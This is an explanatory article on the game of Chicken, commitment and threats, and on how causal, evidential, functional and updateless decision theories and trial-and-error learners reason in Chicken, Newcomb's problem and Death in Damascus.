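# Chicken, threats and commitment: how causal, functional and updateless agents deadlock, and how they might cooperate

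## What is the game of Chicken, and what is a deadlock?

Chicken is a game for two players in which each wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Whoever swerves first loses face as the "chicken", but if neither swerves, they crash. In 1959 Bertrand Russell compared the dare to the nuclear policies of East and West, and political scientists and economists still use it to model crises in which backing down is humiliating but refusing to do so may be fatal. Biologists call the same game Hawk–Dove. Two animals want the same territory, and each can either fight for it or only make a display. The harm from a serious fight outweighs the value of the territory.

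Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It describes such a contest with a table of payoffs, which are numbers for how much a player values each outcome, including any pride or fear. Each driver can choose Swerve (give way) or Straight (not give way). In each cell, the first number is the payoff for the driver who picks the row, and the second is the payoff for the driver who picks the column.

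| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

These numbers, and all calculations that use them, are illustrative. The game is Chicken because of the order of the payoffs, in which each player prefers winning to a tie, a tie to losing face, and losing face to the crash.

Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the table turns Chicken into the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players can each cooperate (Swerve) or defect (Straight). A crash is now worth 1 to each driver, and swerving alone is worth 0. Straight is then the better choice whatever the other driver does, since it gives 4 instead of 3 against Swerve and 1 instead of 0 against Straight. Neither driver needs to predict what the other will do. Both go Straight and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had both swerved.

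In Chicken, a driver's best move depends on what the other driver does. The best response to a move is the reply with the highest payoff, which is Straight against Swerve and Swerve against Straight. This makes a reputation for stubbornness valuable. A driver who convinces the other that she will go Straight gets a payoff of 4, because the other's best response is to swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains nothing by convincing the other that she will defect, since the other would have defected anyway.

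### Three equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could switch to Straight and get 4 instead of 3. The crash is not one either, because either driver could swerve and get 1 instead of 0. The two outcomes in which one driver goes Straight and the other swerves are equilibria, because the first driver would get 3 instead of 4 by swerving, and the second would get 0 instead of 1 by going Straight.

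A third equilibrium uses mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the other driver goes Straight with probability p. Then:

- Swerve earns 3(1 − p) + 1p, which is 3 − 2p.
- Straight earns 4(1 − p) + 0p, which is 4 − 4p.

The two are equal when p is 1/2. A driver then does equally well with either move and may as well toss a coin. If both drivers toss coins, each is responding as well as possible to the other. Each earns 2 on average, and they crash a quarter of the time because all four cells of the table are equally likely.

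The crash rate depends heavily on how bad the crash is. If a crash were worth −98 instead of 0, then by the same calculation each driver would go Straight only one time in a hundred. They would crash once in ten thousand games and each earn 2.98 on average. A worse crash leaves both drivers better off in this equilibrium because they go Straight less often.

None of the three equilibria is a satisfying guide to how to drive. The two lopsided ones avoid a crash, but nothing in the table explains why one driver rather than the other should lose, since any argument the first driver has for going Straight is also available to the second. The mixed equilibrium treats the drivers alike, but they sometimes crash. It also gives each driver little reason to toss a fair coin. Doing so keeps the other driver indifferent, but either driver would do just as well with a biased coin as long as the other's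 was fair.

### A shared signal

Drivers at a crossroads do better than this because they have a traffic light. In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann generalized this idea as the correlated equilibrium. A random signal gives each player a recommended move, and nobody can gain by disobeying as long as the others obey.

For the table above, suppose a third party whom both drivers trust draws one of three cards with equal probability. One card has both drivers swerve. On each of the other two, one driver goes Straight and the other swerves. The third party tells each driver only that driver's own move. Suppose also that the other driver obeys. A driver who hears "Straight" knows that the other has heard "Swerve", so obeying gives 4 instead of 3. A driver who hears "Swerve" could be on either of two cards, and on one of them the other driver goes Straight. Obeying therefore gives 3 or 1 with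 equal probability, and disobeying gives 4 or 0, so both average 2. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and if both obey, they never crash. Each then gets 3, 4 or 1 with equal probability, or 8/3 on average.

That is more than the 2 of the mixed equilibrium and the 2.5 that the drivers would get from a public coin toss to decide who swerves, but less than the 3 that both would get by always swerving. They cannot reach 3 because a driver told "Swerve" is already indifferent between obeying and disobeying. If the card on which both swerve came up more than a third of the time, that driver would think it more likely than not that the other had been told the same, and would go Straight. The instructions must be secret for the same reason, since a driver who saw the whole card would go Straight whenever it told both to swerve.

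Animals use something like a shared signal, which is who was there first. In many species the owner of a territory fights and the intruder leaves. In at least one species of spider the occupant leaves when an intruder arrives, and in the game this convention is just as stable. Either convention works as long as both sides read the signal the same way. Two strangers have no such signal if they have never agreed on a custom or on a third party to provide one.

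### Commitment

A player without a shared signal can try to change the game before it starts. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), which covers bargaining situations such as two dynamite trucks meeting on a road wide enough for one. He argued that the tactics that settle such contests involve "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

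The standard example of this tactic is a driver who pulls out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. The South China Morning Post's obituary comment *Thomas Schelling, master of game theory, saved world from nuclear apocalypse* credits Schelling with the advice, while other writers trace it to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, whose *On Escalation* came out in 1965. The driver without a wheel can only go Straight. The other driver now gets 1 by swerving or 0 by going Straight, and so swerves. Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* explains that throwing away the wheel turns a one-stage game into a two-stage game. The second stage has a single equilibrium, in which the driver who threw away the wheel wins.

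The trick works only if the other driver sees it and the first driver cannot undo it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, and plans to announce it a few days later. The attack comes before the announcement, so the attacker doesn't know about the machine and isn't deterred.

Schelling worked through an example with prices. A buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both facts and holds out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling points out that the seller can get around the bet by offering the third party a modest sum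 to release the buyer. Many real commitments can be undone in a similar way.

Losing an option, or losing control, can help someone, though this seems odd. In passages from *On Escalation* that the Hudson Institute has collected, Kahn uses the phrase "rationality of irrationality" for tactics that gain a rational advantage from irrational conduct, or from the mere expectation of it. Schelling observes that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

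A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choice. It may depend on what others do, as in "I will swerve if you do". A driver who throws away the steering wheel is instead an unconditional committer, a player that goes Straight whatever the other does.

### Threats

A threat has much the same structure as Chicken. Suppose a union demands a large raise and threatens to strike. If the employer yields, the union gets 4 and the employer gets 1. If the employer refuses and the union backs down, the union gets 1 and the employer gets 4. A strike gives each side 0, and a moderate settlement gives each 3. Hwang (2025), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, lists strikes, trade wars and the escalation of wars as cases of bargaining in which the disaster can hurt the side that threatens it.

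The order of moves is the main difference. The employer answers first, and only then does the union decide whether to strike. By that time a strike can no longer win the raise, at least in this one encounter, and the union would be better off with 1 than with 0. An employer who expects the union to choose freely at that point will refuse. The union therefore needs a commitment, and Schelling describes how union officials make one. Before the talks they persuade their members that the company could easily pay $2 an hour and that only incompetent negotiators would come back with much less. Once the members believe it, the officials can no longer accept $1.60 even if they want to. (Whether the employer should refuse even then is a question on which the decision theories below disagree.)

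Few people can credibly threaten certain catastrophe, but they can start something that may get out of hand. Strategists call this brinkmanship. Schelling, quoted by Hwang, writes that "the risk is intended, but not the disaster." The values in the table determine how large the risk must be. If refusal leads to a crash with probability q, and otherwise the threatener backs down, refusing is worth 4(1 − q) to the target and yielding is worth 1. Yielding is better only when q is above 75%. If a crash is worth −98 instead of 0, a risk of 3% is enough. This is why brinkmanship suits nuclear crises better than wage disputes, and why Kahn could describe escalation as a "competition in risk-taking".

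### Three kinds of standoff

A deadlock occurs when neither player yields, even though each would rather yield than crash. Deadlocks can have different causes that look the same to an observer but need different remedies.

The simplest kind of deadlock is a crash between simultaneous choices. Two drivers decide at the same instant, and both drive straight, each hoping that the other will swerve. This can happen even if neither reasoned badly. In the mixed equilibrium, it happens in a quarter of all games. The cause is missing information, since either driver would have swerved if they had known in time that the other would drive straight.

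Two bargainers can deadlock if each makes a binding commitment before learning of the other's. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If people bargain face to face, whoever speaks first wins. He then has them bargain by letter, with each oath binding from the moment it is signed. A buyer signs an oath to pay no more than $16,000 while the seller's oath to take no less than $19,000 is already in the post. When the letters arrive, both parties understand what has happened, but their oaths still prevent a sale. Similarly, two drivers in Chicken will crash if each throws out the steering wheel before seeing the other do it.

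The letters also give each side an unpleasant incentive to commit before it learns what the other has done, a situation later writers call a commitment race. Schelling notes that a bargainer who cannot receive mail has an advantage, provided the other side knows this, because no message can deter that bargainer from committing.

Mutual prediction can also fail to reach an answer. Each driver tries to predict the other's choice, which depends in turn on what the first driver will do. Schelling gives the bargainer's version: "I must concede because he won't. He won't because he thinks I will." This reasoning has no natural end. A person gets tired and does something, but a computer program that runs a copy of its opponent's program, which in turn runs a copy of the first, may never produce a move. The outcome then depends on the default. A car keeps going while its driver thinks, so two drivers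 who stay undecided both go Straight.

A trusted dealer with three cards can prevent a crash when the drivers choose simultaneously, but not when both have already thrown away their steering wheels. To avoid conflicting commitments, a driver needs to see the other's commitment before making their own, or make a commitment that includes an exception. A time limit on thinking stops the drivers from endlessly predicting each other, but it doesn't determine which move a driver should make when time runs out.

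### Four decision theories

Decision theory studies how a single agent (a person, a firm, a program) should choose, given its beliefs and goals. Rival theories mostly agree when the agent's choice is connected to the rest of the world only through its effects. They disagree when another party predicts the agent, copies it or reasons as it does, as can easily happen in Chicken.

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and she put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would take only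 that box. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), her predictions are right 99% of the time.

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the best probability-weighted average value. The prediction has already been made, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If the chance that box B is full is p, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 × p on average, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the agent takes both, and usually gets $1,000. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrational people, but that this is no reason to become irrational at the last moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that they can grant that it would have been rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand. A CDT agent that could bind itself before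 the prediction would do so, for the same reason that a driver in Chicken might throw out the steering wheel.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** has the agent choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The agent uses probabilities conditional on the act, such as the probability of getting the million given that it takes only box B. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only box B has an expected value of $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of $11,000, since the agent gets a certain $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million. The EDT agent therefore takes only box B, and would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

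Under **functional decision theory (FDT)**, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. A link that holds because two results come from the same or related computations is a logical dependence (Yudkowsky and Soares call it subjunctive dependence). The FDT agent reasons that if its procedure outputs "one box", the predictor's model very probably did too, so it takes one box. In reply to the complaint that the problem rewards irrationality, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, and that any agent is free to take one box.

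FDT and EDT agents make the same choice in Newcomb's problem, so Yudkowsky and Soares add a second case to separate them. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the standard reading, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke because their choice does not affect the lesion and the lesion does not model their choice. Some defenders of EDT have versions of the theory on which an agent would also smoke.

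**Updateless decision theory (UDT)**, a close relative of FDT that goes back to a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai, has the agent follow the policy that looked best from its prior, without revising it after later observations. A policy is a plan for what to do after each possible observation, and the prior is the set of beliefs the agent starts with. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the best policy is to take one box. In a variant, box B is also glass, and the predictor puts the million in it only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind even after seeing the million. A CDT or EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because the prediction is no longer in doubt. A UDT agent leaves the thousand in box A, because before it looked, the policy of leaving the thousand was worth about $990,000 and the policy of taking it was worth about $11,000.

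A driver who follows causal decision theory (CDT) swerves after seeing the other driver throw their steering wheel out of the window, because swerving now gives a payoff of 1 and going Straight gives 0. A driver who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) may still go Straight, if never yielding to that trick looked like the best policy before the race began.

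## How does a causal decision theorist play Chicken?

A CDT agent swerves if the other driver has already thrown the steering wheel out of the window. When neither driver has committed, CDT gives no answer until the agent has a belief about what the other driver will do. Suppose Ann, who follows CDT, thinks Bob will go Straight with probability q. By the same calculation as for the mixed equilibrium, Straight is better for her if q is below 1/2, and Swerve is better if q is above 1/2. For example, if she thinks Bob goes Straight one time in five, Straight is worth 3.2 and Swerve 2.6, so she goes Straight.

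CDT does not determine q. Ann could estimate it from Bob's past games or from how drivers usually behave. But if Bob also follows CDT and also thinks that Ann goes Straight one time in five, he goes Straight too, and they crash. Both apply the theory correctly, but to a false belief. They might discover the error by thinking longer, since Ann's reasons for going Straight apply equally to Bob. Once Ann notices this, she should raise q, and if q is high enough, swerving is the better choice.

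### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for decisions like this one, where deciding is itself evidence about the outcome. An act is ratifiable if, assuming the agent has chosen it, no alternative has a higher expected utility. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, put the test in causal terms. The agent supposes that she has chosen an act, works out what she would then believe about the other player, and compares the causal effects of all her options while holding those beliefs fixed. Harper advises her to choose the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility by her present beliefs. If no option is ratifiable, he accepts that CDT makes no recommendation.

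In Chicken, the result depends on how Ann thinks Bob's move is related to hers. If she thinks the moves are unrelated, supposing that she has chosen gives her no new information about his, so the ratifiable act is whichever is better at her current q.

If she thinks Bob can read her and will make his best response, both moves are ratifiable. If she supposes she has chosen Straight, she expects Bob to swerve, and if she supposes she has chosen Swerve, she expects him to go Straight. Either way, her move is the best response to his.

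If a causal decision theorist thinks that Bob will make the same move she does, neither move is ratifiable. After choosing Straight, she would expect a crash and prefer to swerve. After choosing Swerve, she would expect Bob to swerve too and prefer to go Straight.

### Deliberating in rounds

Ratifiability tests finished decisions, whereas the philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled the thinking that leads up to a decision, most fully in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. In his model, an undecided agent assigns probabilities to her own possible acts. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the resulting feedback loop. The agent's probabilities for her acts are evidence about the state of the world, and her beliefs about the world determine how good each act looks, which changes how likely she is to choose it.

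Skyrms requires only that the agent's rule for changing her mind "seeks the good". The rule may raise the probability of an act only if that act is better than her current mixture of acts, and it must raise the total probability of all such acts. In a game, each player also works through the other's calculation and uses the result as her new estimate of what the other will do. This assumes that each player's starting probabilities and rule are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, both know that both know them, and so on.

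*Dynamic Deliberation* (Harper 1993) works through examples with a rule that Skyrms took from evolutionary game theory. In each round, the agent updates the probability of each act by multiplying it by the act's expected utility and dividing by the expected utility of her current mixture. Suppose Ann and Bob both start with a 20% probability of going Straight. For each, Straight is worth 3.2, Swerve is worth 2.6, and the current mixture is worth 0.2 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 2.6, or 2.72. The new probability of Straight is 0.2 × 3.2 / 2.72, or about 23.5%. The next two rounds bring it to 27.1% and 30.6%. Straight's advantage over Swerve shrinks as both drivers become more likely to choose it, and the probability settles at 50%.

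Now suppose Ann starts at 22% and Bob at 20%, and both know this. The table compares their probabilities of going Straight with those of two identical drivers.

| Round | Each of two identical drivers | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| 5 | 37% | 40% | 35% |
| 10 | 46% | 52% | 40% |
| 15 | 49% | 65% | 31% |
| 20 | 50% | 83% | 7% |
| 25 | 50% | 95% | under 1% |

For about nine rounds, Ann and Bob both lean more and more towards Straight, much as the identical drivers do. Then Ann's probability of going Straight passes 50%, and Swerve becomes Bob's better move. As Bob shifts towards Swerve, Straight looks even better to Ann. Close to the half-and-half mixture, each round shrinks any deviation the drivers share by about a quarter, but widens any gap between them by about a quarter. The mixture is therefore stable only if the drivers are exactly alike. Even a tiny gap eventually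 sends one to Straight and the other to Swerve.

Other rules change how fast this process runs more than where it ends. *Models of Strategic Reasoning* (Pacuit 2012) describes one of Skyrms's rules, which has an "index of caution" that is higher for agents who change their minds more slowly. Starting from 20%, a driver with an index of 10 moves to 23.7% in the first round, and a driver with an index of 1 moves to 45.9%. But all rules that seek the good have the same resting points. When the players have the common knowledge that Skyrms assumes, the points where both rest are exactly the game's Nash equilibria.

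The equilibrium they reach depends on their starting probabilities. Harper objects that Skyrms's approach needs some limit on which starting probabilities are reasonable. In one of his examples, players who start with even odds end up at an equilibrium that he argues rational players would reject. The lack of such a limit is especially awkward in Chicken, where any reason for Ann to start out more stubborn is also a reason for Bob to do so. It can also lead to a crash. Suppose each driver believes that they started at 22% and the other started at 20%. Each works through the rounds in the table, concludes that the other will swerve, and goes Straight.

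### Facing an exact copy

If Bob is an exact copy of Ann, she has no small difference between them to exploit, and she must expect him to be as inclined as she is towards either option. If she leans towards Straight, she expects a crash, so Swerve looks better, but if she then leans towards Swerve, she expects Bob to swerve too, so Straight looks better again.

Philosophers know this predicament from Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes the story in full. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there, as planned. To turn this into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper suppose that Death follows an appointment book written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that the man knows this. If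 he decides to go to Aleppo, he has strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, and he should stay in Damascus. If he decides to stay, he has strong evidence that it lists Damascus, and he should go. The man wants to be where Death isn't, just as a driver in Chicken wants to make the move the other driver doesn't.

Making one option slightly better does not remove the problem. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, considers a version in which survival is worth 10 and travelling to Aleppo subtracts 1 from the payoff. An EDT agent stays in Damascus, because Death will probably find him anywhere and staying avoids that loss. A CDT agent still wavers. If he deliberates until neither city looks better, he flees with a probability slightly below one half.

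A copy does not always cause this trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, who know that they think alike. A CDT agent defects and then expects her twin to defect too, but this gives her no reason to change her mind, because defecting is better whatever the twin does. Chicken is different because the better move depends on what the other driver does.

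The only stable state for Ann is a 50% probability of going Straight. If she and her copy each toss their own coin, they are back at the mixed equilibrium, with an average of 2 each. Both would have earned 3 by swerving. Ann can't settle on that outcome because CDT has her treat Bob's move as a fact that her own move does not affect, however closely the two match. (EDT and FDT agents, who treat the moves as linked, both swerve.)

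Harper defends such mixtures with a game that the philosopher Reed Richter had used to argue for EDT. Two like-minded partners each choose between a safe act and a risky one. Each gets 10 if both play safe, 100 if they choose differently, and −1,000 if both take the risk. Richter held that one ought to play safe. Harper answers that the only stable choice is to play safe with probability 92.44%. This is worth 16.8 on average, more than the 10 from both playing safe, even though both partners take the risk about once in 175 games.

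This defence does not carry over to Chicken. Richter's partners always receive equal payoffs, so the stable mixture is also the best they can do if both use the same strategy. In Chicken, a driver who goes Straight against Swerve gains at the other's expense, and both drivers do worse with the stable mixture than if both always swerved.

### Acting on unstable beliefs

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan used similar cases to argue against CDT. In one, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and holding fire 0. Mary has trained as a shooter, but most people who shoot at a rival have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Since she doesn't expect to shoot, she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit, so CDT recommends shooting. Yet once she decides to shoot, she expects to miss. Egan concludes that CDT endorses an act the agent confidently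 expects to make things worse.

Armendt replies that Egan takes advice based on Mary's earlier beliefs and applies it after those beliefs have changed. CDT evaluates acts by the agent's current beliefs, so once Mary expects to miss, it recommends holding fire. If she then comes to think that she lacks the lesion, it again recommends shooting. Her deliberation may end because she gets tired or is interrupted. On Armendt's view, the rational act is whichever is best by her beliefs at that point.

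Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both think that only the resting point of deliberation counts. Arntzenius starts from Piaf's maxim, named after the singer Édith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. He concludes that she must always be at the resting point and should perform the corresponding mixed act. Joyce starts from the rule that an agent should use all the relevant information she can get for free. Deliberation keeps providing more until she reaches the resting point, where her options are tied and she may choose either.

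Armendt objects that deliberation usually uses time or other resources, so stopping early can be rational. He still sees little practical difference between the three views, and suggests that a person who recognizes such a problem should "just pick".

The difference matters more when the other player is a copy. If Ann and Bob start at 20% and act immediately, both go Straight and crash. If they deliberate to the resting point and just pick, exact copies will presumably pick alike, so they will either both swerve or both crash. They get the payoffs of the mixed equilibrium only if they toss separate coins.

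Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that even a coin toss does not protect the man if Death can foresee where he will actually go. Harper had assumed that Death can predict the probabilities a person chooses, but not how the coin will land. Plommer points out that this assumption would give the man an even chance of cheating Death, which defeats the point of the story.

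The same problem arises in Chicken if Ann and Bob are programs that use the same random numbers. If both decide by tossing a fair coin, half the time they both swerve and get 3, and half the time they both crash and get 0, so the coin toss is worth 1.5 to each. But once Ann has decided to toss the coin, she thinks Bob is equally likely to go Straight or swerve, and she calculates causally that either move is worth 2 to her. She would therefore rather make either move outright than toss the coin, so the coin toss is not ratifiable. No other mixture is ratifiable either.

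According to Plommer, Arntzenius misses this because he values a mixed decision at the average value of its component acts. That is correct only if the result of the coin toss is independent of what the other party does. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account, which has a similar process of deliberation without relying on mixed decisions.

### Buying a commitment

A CDT agent can escape this instability if one driver moves first. If Bob has already thrown out his steering wheel, Ann swerves, because her choice cannot change his commitment. She swerves even if he committed only because he expected her to give way.

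If Bob also follows CDT, the same reasoning gives Ann a motive to throw out her own wheel first, where he can see it. She should be willing to give up as much as 2 units of payoff to do this if the alternative is the mixed equilibrium, and as much as 3 if the alternative is that Bob commits first and leaves her with 1. This follows from standard CDT, since throwing out the wheel causes Bob to swerve.

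Commitments are just as useful for threats. Harper applies Skyrms's rounds to a game in which one player threatens another. If the target complies, the threatener gets 1 and the target gets 0.5. If the target defies the threat, the threatener can back down, getting 0.5 while the target gets 1, or carry out the threat, leaving both with 0. Each player starts out equally likely to choose either option. After six rounds, the threatener is 98% likely to back down and the target is about 90% likely to defy. If the threatener chooses only after seeing the target's defiance, a single round makes backing down certain. If its opponents know that it would back down, a CDT agent has good reason to buy a machine that carries out its threats automatically.

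A CDT agent values a commitment only for its effects, so Ann would give up nothing to make one that Bob can't see, or to make one after Bob has chosen, even if he based his choice on an accurate prediction of hers. If two CDT agents can both commit, they also have a new contest over who commits first, called a commitment race.

An agent who failed to commit in time may still be rational to swerve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the rationality of an act in the agent's present circumstances from the rationality of her conduct as a whole, including any earlier mistakes. CDT evaluates the act, so even if Ann was foolish to arrive without a commitment, she is right to swerve given that Bob has one.

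### Agents that learn by trial and error

A machine can end up in much the same position as a CDT agent without following an explicit decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that try actions, estimate the value of each from the rewards, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Their environments respond to the agent's policy as well as to the action it takes.

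Bell and colleagues' motivating example is close to Chicken. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving probably does better. But once such cars are common and everyone knows they are careful, other drivers can cut them off. Bell and colleagues cite reports that people already bully timid self-driving cars.

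They proved that if such an agent's value estimates become accurate and its policy converges, it must converge to a ratifiable policy, in which every action the agent takes is the best available given the policy itself. When the agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable only if it forms a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. In Chicken, the only such policy is to choose Swerve or Straight with equal probability. A learner that plays against its own policy can't settle on always swerving, even though this would earn it 3 instead of the 2 it gets from mixing, because each experiment with Straight would then earn 4.

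Some learners never settle on a policy. An "epsilon-greedy" agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that it occasionally picks at random. It can't settle in Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy there is an even mixture and the agent never mixes evenly. "Softmax" agents choose actions with higher estimates more often, and favor them more strongly over time. In experiments, they reliably found the ratifiable mixture in a lopsided version of Death in Damascus, as long as this preference strengthened slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which softmax agents never settle, even when the preference strengthens slowly.

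An agent can do better by never settling on one move than by settling. Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent plays Chicken against an opponent with the same policy, experiments one time in a hundred, and estimates each move's value as the average of its past rewards. Most of the time both players swerve and get 3. Successful experiments with Straight earn 4 and gradually push its estimated value above 3. Both players then switch to Straight and crash, which lowers the estimate again. One crash cancels three successful experiments, so in the long run the agent goes Straight only about 1.3% of the time and earns almost 3 per game.

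More recent work takes the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working agent for small Newcomb-like problems. The agent considers a range of possible environments and plans for the worst expected result. In Chicken, a policy of going Straight with probability p earns an expected payoff of 3 − p − 2p² against an opponent that independently follows the same policy. The payoff is highest when p is 0, so an agent that compares whole policies and knows its opponent follows the same one will always swerve.

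## Do two agents that reason alike avoid the crash?

Suppose Ann and Bob use the same decision procedure, give it the same information, and both know this. The procedure will produce the same move for both, so either both swerve and get 3 each, or both go Straight and get 0. Each prefers 3, so each should swerve.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this argument famous in a 1983 column on the Prisoner's Dilemma, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). The column's main claim is that valid reasoning must lead everyone to the same conclusion. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the United States who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. Likewise, ideal reasoners who face the same dilemma must reach the same answer. A player who sees this only has to ask whether she would rather have everyone cooperate or everyone defect. Hofstadter called such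 players superrational, and added that each must count on the others to reason this way.

Even if the others have already chosen, your own choice can change what you expect them to have chosen. Hofstadter imagines their answers to the division problem lying on your desk in sealed envelopes. If you catch a mistake and change your own answer from 49 to 39, the answers in the envelopes stay the same, but you now expect them to be 39.

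Hofstadter also tried the dilemma on twenty friends, each of whom chose one move to play against all the others. He expected most to cooperate. Fourteen defected and won $43 each, while the six cooperators won $15 each. Two players who were married to each other chose different moves. The friends evidently did not all reason alike, even though they were similar people with identical instructions.

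In *Superrational types*, Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) define a superrational outcome as one in which all players act alike and none would do better in any other outcome where all act alike. Every symmetric game has one, because players who act alike there get equal payoffs and so agree on which common act is best. In Chicken, the superrational outcome is that both swerve. Asymmetric games may have none. For example, if one player prefers that both go to a boxing match and the other prefers that both go to the ballet, no common choice is best for both. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) tries to extend superrationality to such games by dropping the assumption that one player's choice stays fixed when the other's changes.

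### Two reasons to swerve

EDT and FDT both tell copies to swerve, but they justify it differently. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the rival theories as different ways of calculating an expected payoff U:

- CDT: E[U | do(act), observations]
- EDT: E[U | act, observations]
- FDT: E[U | do(policy)]

Here "do" means setting something from outside, so that it no longer carries information about its causes. A CDT driver who imagines setting her act to Swerve therefore learns nothing about Bob. An EDT driver treats her act as evidence about Bob's. If she swerves, the procedure they share must output Swerve, so Bob swerves too.

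An FDT driver imagines setting the policy itself. MacDermott and colleagues point out that when two agents run the same source code, this could mean either changing the program in one machine, which leaves the twin unchanged, or changing what the code compiles to everywhere, which changes the twin too. FDT uses the second meaning. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concludes that an agent who controls the output of her own algorithm also controls her twin's, because both run the same algorithm.

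The difference matters when drivers resemble each other for some reason other than shared reasoning. Suppose Bob is Ann's brother and drives on impulse. Half of all families carry a gene for boldness. People with the gene go Straight 70% of the time and people without it 10% of the time, so Bob goes Straight 40% of the time overall. If Ann takes these figures to apply to her too, going Straight is evidence that the family has the gene, and raises the chance that Bob goes Straight to 62.5%. Swerving lowers it to 25%. By EDT's calculation, Swerve is worth 2.5 and Straight 1.5. An FDT driver ignores the gene, because it neither runs nor predicts her decision procedure. She leaves Bob's chance at 40% and goes Straight, which is worth 2.4 against 2.2 for Swerve. (As with the smoking lesion, some versions of EDT would agree with her, on the grounds that Ann can already feel how bold she is.)

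### How alike is alike enough?

Few drivers are exact copies. Let r be the probability that Bob makes the same move as Ann, whichever move she makes. Then:

- Swerve earns 3r + 1(1 − r), which is 1 + 2r.
- Straight earns 0r + 4(1 − r), which is 4 − 4r.

Swerving is better when r is above 1/2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma made by swapping Chicken's two lowest payoffs, cooperating is better only when r is above 2/3. A lower r is enough in Chicken because a driver who swerves alone still does better than one who crashes.

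The words "whichever move she makes" are essential, because two drivers can agree often just because one move is popular. Suppose 90% of drivers swerve, each deciding independently. Two of them will make the same move 82% of the time, but Ann's choice is no evidence about Bob's, so she gets 3.6 on average by going Straight and only 2.8 by swerving.

We can also measure likeness by the probability c that Bob is an exact copy of Ann. Suppose he always swerves if he isn't a copy, which is the case where going Straight is most attractive to Ann. Going Straight earns her 4(1 − c) on average, since it succeeds only against a non-copy, and swerving always earns 3. So she should swerve if c is above 1/4. If non-copies sometimes go Straight, she should swerve at even lower values of c. If a crash is worth −98 instead of 0, a 1% chance that Bob is a copy is enough reason to swerve.

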